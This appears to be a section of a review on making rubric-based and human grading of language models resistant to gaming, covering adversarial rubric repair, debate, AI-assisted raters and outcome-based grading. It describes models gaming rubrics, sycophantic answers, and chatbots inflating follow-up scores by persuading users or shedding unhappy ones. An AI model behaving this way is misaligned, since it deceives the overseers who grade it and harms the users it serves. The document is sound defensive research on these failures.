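RubricArmor looks for missing or vague criteria in a rubric and tries to repair them before training. One AI model writes a bad answer designed to get full marks under the rubric. An AI judge checks that it does, and another confirms that the answer has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the changes. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

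In one of the paper's examples, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a criterion about the rest of the answer. An attack on an empathy rubric might produce a reply that names the user's anger, says it makes sense, and encourages them to send a cruel message. The repaired rubric would have to penalise the encouragement.

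Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written directly by an AI model. When a model described possible defects without writing a bad answer, the figure was 71.7%. A concrete example of failure seems more useful than general criticism, perhaps because the system can check it.

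Models trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, again according to an AI judge. The researchers didn't track whether gaming fell during training, and they call their evidence on that point indirect. If the AI judge that confirms defects is biased toward warm phrases, the repaired rubric may reward them too.

An AI judge can be told to quote the words in an answer that satisfy a criterion. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini do this and checked that its quotations appeared in the answers, so that models wouldn't earn credit for merely claiming to meet a rubric. They used the quotations only to evaluate answers, not to train models.

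Quotations would help less with empathy. A judge can quote "That sounds really stressful", but this shows only that the reply contains the sentence, not that it suits the user. A stricter rule could require the judge to quote part of the user's message and the part of the reply that responds to it, which would at least expose replies that could be sent to anyone.

**Checking without the rubric** can reveal faults that all these methods miss. Mahmoud and colleagues' AI judges strongly preferred a trained model's medical answers when they used the rubric and the original model's when they didn't. A developer could regularly show people two unlabelled answers, one from before training and one from during it, and ask which they would rather receive. Their choices will reflect their own preferences, including a preference for warmth. The comparison also stays independent only if the developer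 doesn't use it as another training reward.

### Helping raters find errors

Raters who lack time or knowledge may do better if an AI system helps them. In the fact-checking study, the AI system judged 87.7% of sentences correctly, more than people did. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' combined answers were right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict where it was confident and people's verdicts elsewhere, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Giving those people search results and quoted evidence raised it to 91.3%.

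Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence as well as the evidence. Evidence alone helped them when the AI was right and didn't mislead them when it was wrong. But as raters improved with practice, evidence stopped helping, and more directive help made them less accurate. Developers therefore can't assume that a rating tool that works in one test will keep working.

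AI-written critiques carry the same risk of over-reliance. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier test of CriticGPT, an AI system that criticises answers, in which a person and the critic together did no better than the critic alone. Critiques can also be wrong. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed criticisms of papers from Nature-family journals. The best-rated human reviewers' criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time, while those from three AI systems were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often. The AI systems raised more significant issues, so a rater would benefit from reading their critiques but would need to check them.

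Debate shows the rater arguments for both sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on unfamiliar scientific topics, with 507 participants in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an argument, and chose again. In a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three short turns. In the comparison condition, *consultancy*, a single copy defended the statement the researchers assigned it, and the participant could ask questions.

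| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a weighted vote among several people | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements after debate were statistically significant (p = 0.028), but people were still often wrong on questions where guessing would be right half the time. The percentages imply that 92 people judged the single debates, so the true accuracy after debate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, had a p-value of 1.0, which is no evidence of a real effect.

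Debate was less dependable with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a way for weaker AI judges to label training data. It cites earlier research in which debate was the most successful of four oversight methods, but all four worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

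These trials concern facts. A debate could show a rater that a comforting reply contains a false claim, or that it ignores half of the user's message. Debate would help less when the disagreement is about whether the person would have wanted advice. It also does not solve the problem, described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), of helping people judge a system they know is usually right.

### Asking recipients, and asking again later

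The most direct change for empathy is to have the person who received the reply rate it, since even experts agreed poorly with support-seekers in the data Kumar and colleagues used. But Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that recipients' immediate ratings favour sycophantic answers, so a model trained only on such ratings could learn to please people in ways that harm them.

*Outcome-based grading* adds a later check. A developer might ask after a month whether the person is less distressed, has settled the conflict, or has spoken to anyone else about it. To compare chatbots fairly, the developer would have to assign users to them at random.

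Trials that measure outcomes have to be large because outcomes depend on much more than a chatbot. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), each group needs about 15.7 / d² people, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes roughly 390 people per group, and detecting 0.1 takes about 1,570. A large company can run a trial that size to compare two versions of a chatbot, but it can't run one for every answer in training.

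A more practical use would be to test the rubric. A developer could follow up with a random sample of users and see which criteria predict how they are doing later. If validation raises immediate ratings but is unrelated to later distress, the developer has reason to give it less weight. People in worse distress may receive more validation to begin with, which would skew the comparison, so the developer could randomly vary how much the chatbot validates.

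Delayed outcomes can also be gamed. If users report their own progress, a chatbot can raise its score by persuading them that they are doing well, or by losing the unhappiest users before the follow-up. Graders would reduce both problems by including people who stop using the chatbot and by measuring some outcomes that it can't easily change just by persuading users they are doing well, such as whether they kept an appointment.

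| Method | Fault addressed | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert training and anchored scales | Raters use the scale differently | Human: experts agree more than crowd workers. AI judges: clearer wording increases agreement | Raters may agree on the wrong thing |
| Averaging raters | Individual error | Human: accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.6% in Jain and colleagues | Leaves shared bias untouched |
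| Length and style adjustment | Preference for surface features | AI judge: one method's gain shrank from 12.3 points to 3.0 in Yang and colleagues | Can remove real quality; misses unmeasured features |
| Blinding | Reactions to the author's identity | Human: AI labels lower empathy ratings | Style may reveal the author |
| Confessions | Lapses that the answer hides | AI judge: nearly 100% accurate on a word-count task, according to Barak and colleagues | Weaker for confusion and for problems nobody asks about |
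| Rubric dropout | Models exploit a fixed list | AI judges: late scores rose by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science in *Rubric Dropout* | Scores still decline; can't supply missing criteria |
| Adversarial repair | Missing or vague criteria | AI judges: accuracy rose from 70.1% to 77.1% in Yang and colleagues | Depends on the AI judge that confirms defects |
| Quoting evidence | Credit for unsupported claims | AI judge: Wang and colleagues used it for evaluation only | A stock phrase is easy to quote |
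| Rubric-free checks | Harm that the rubric can't register | AI judges: preferences reversed without the rubric | Brings in the checkers' own preferences |
| Evidence from an AI assistant | Errors that raters miss | Human: combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% in Jain and colleagues | Stops helping as raters gain practice |
| Debate | One-sided persuasion | Human: accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in Carro and colleagues | People still make many errors; mixed results with AI judges |
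| Recipient ratings and later outcomes | Outsiders can't tell whether a reply helped | Human, indirect: recipients rate sycophantic answers highly despite worse intentions | Slow and expensive; self-reports can be gamed |
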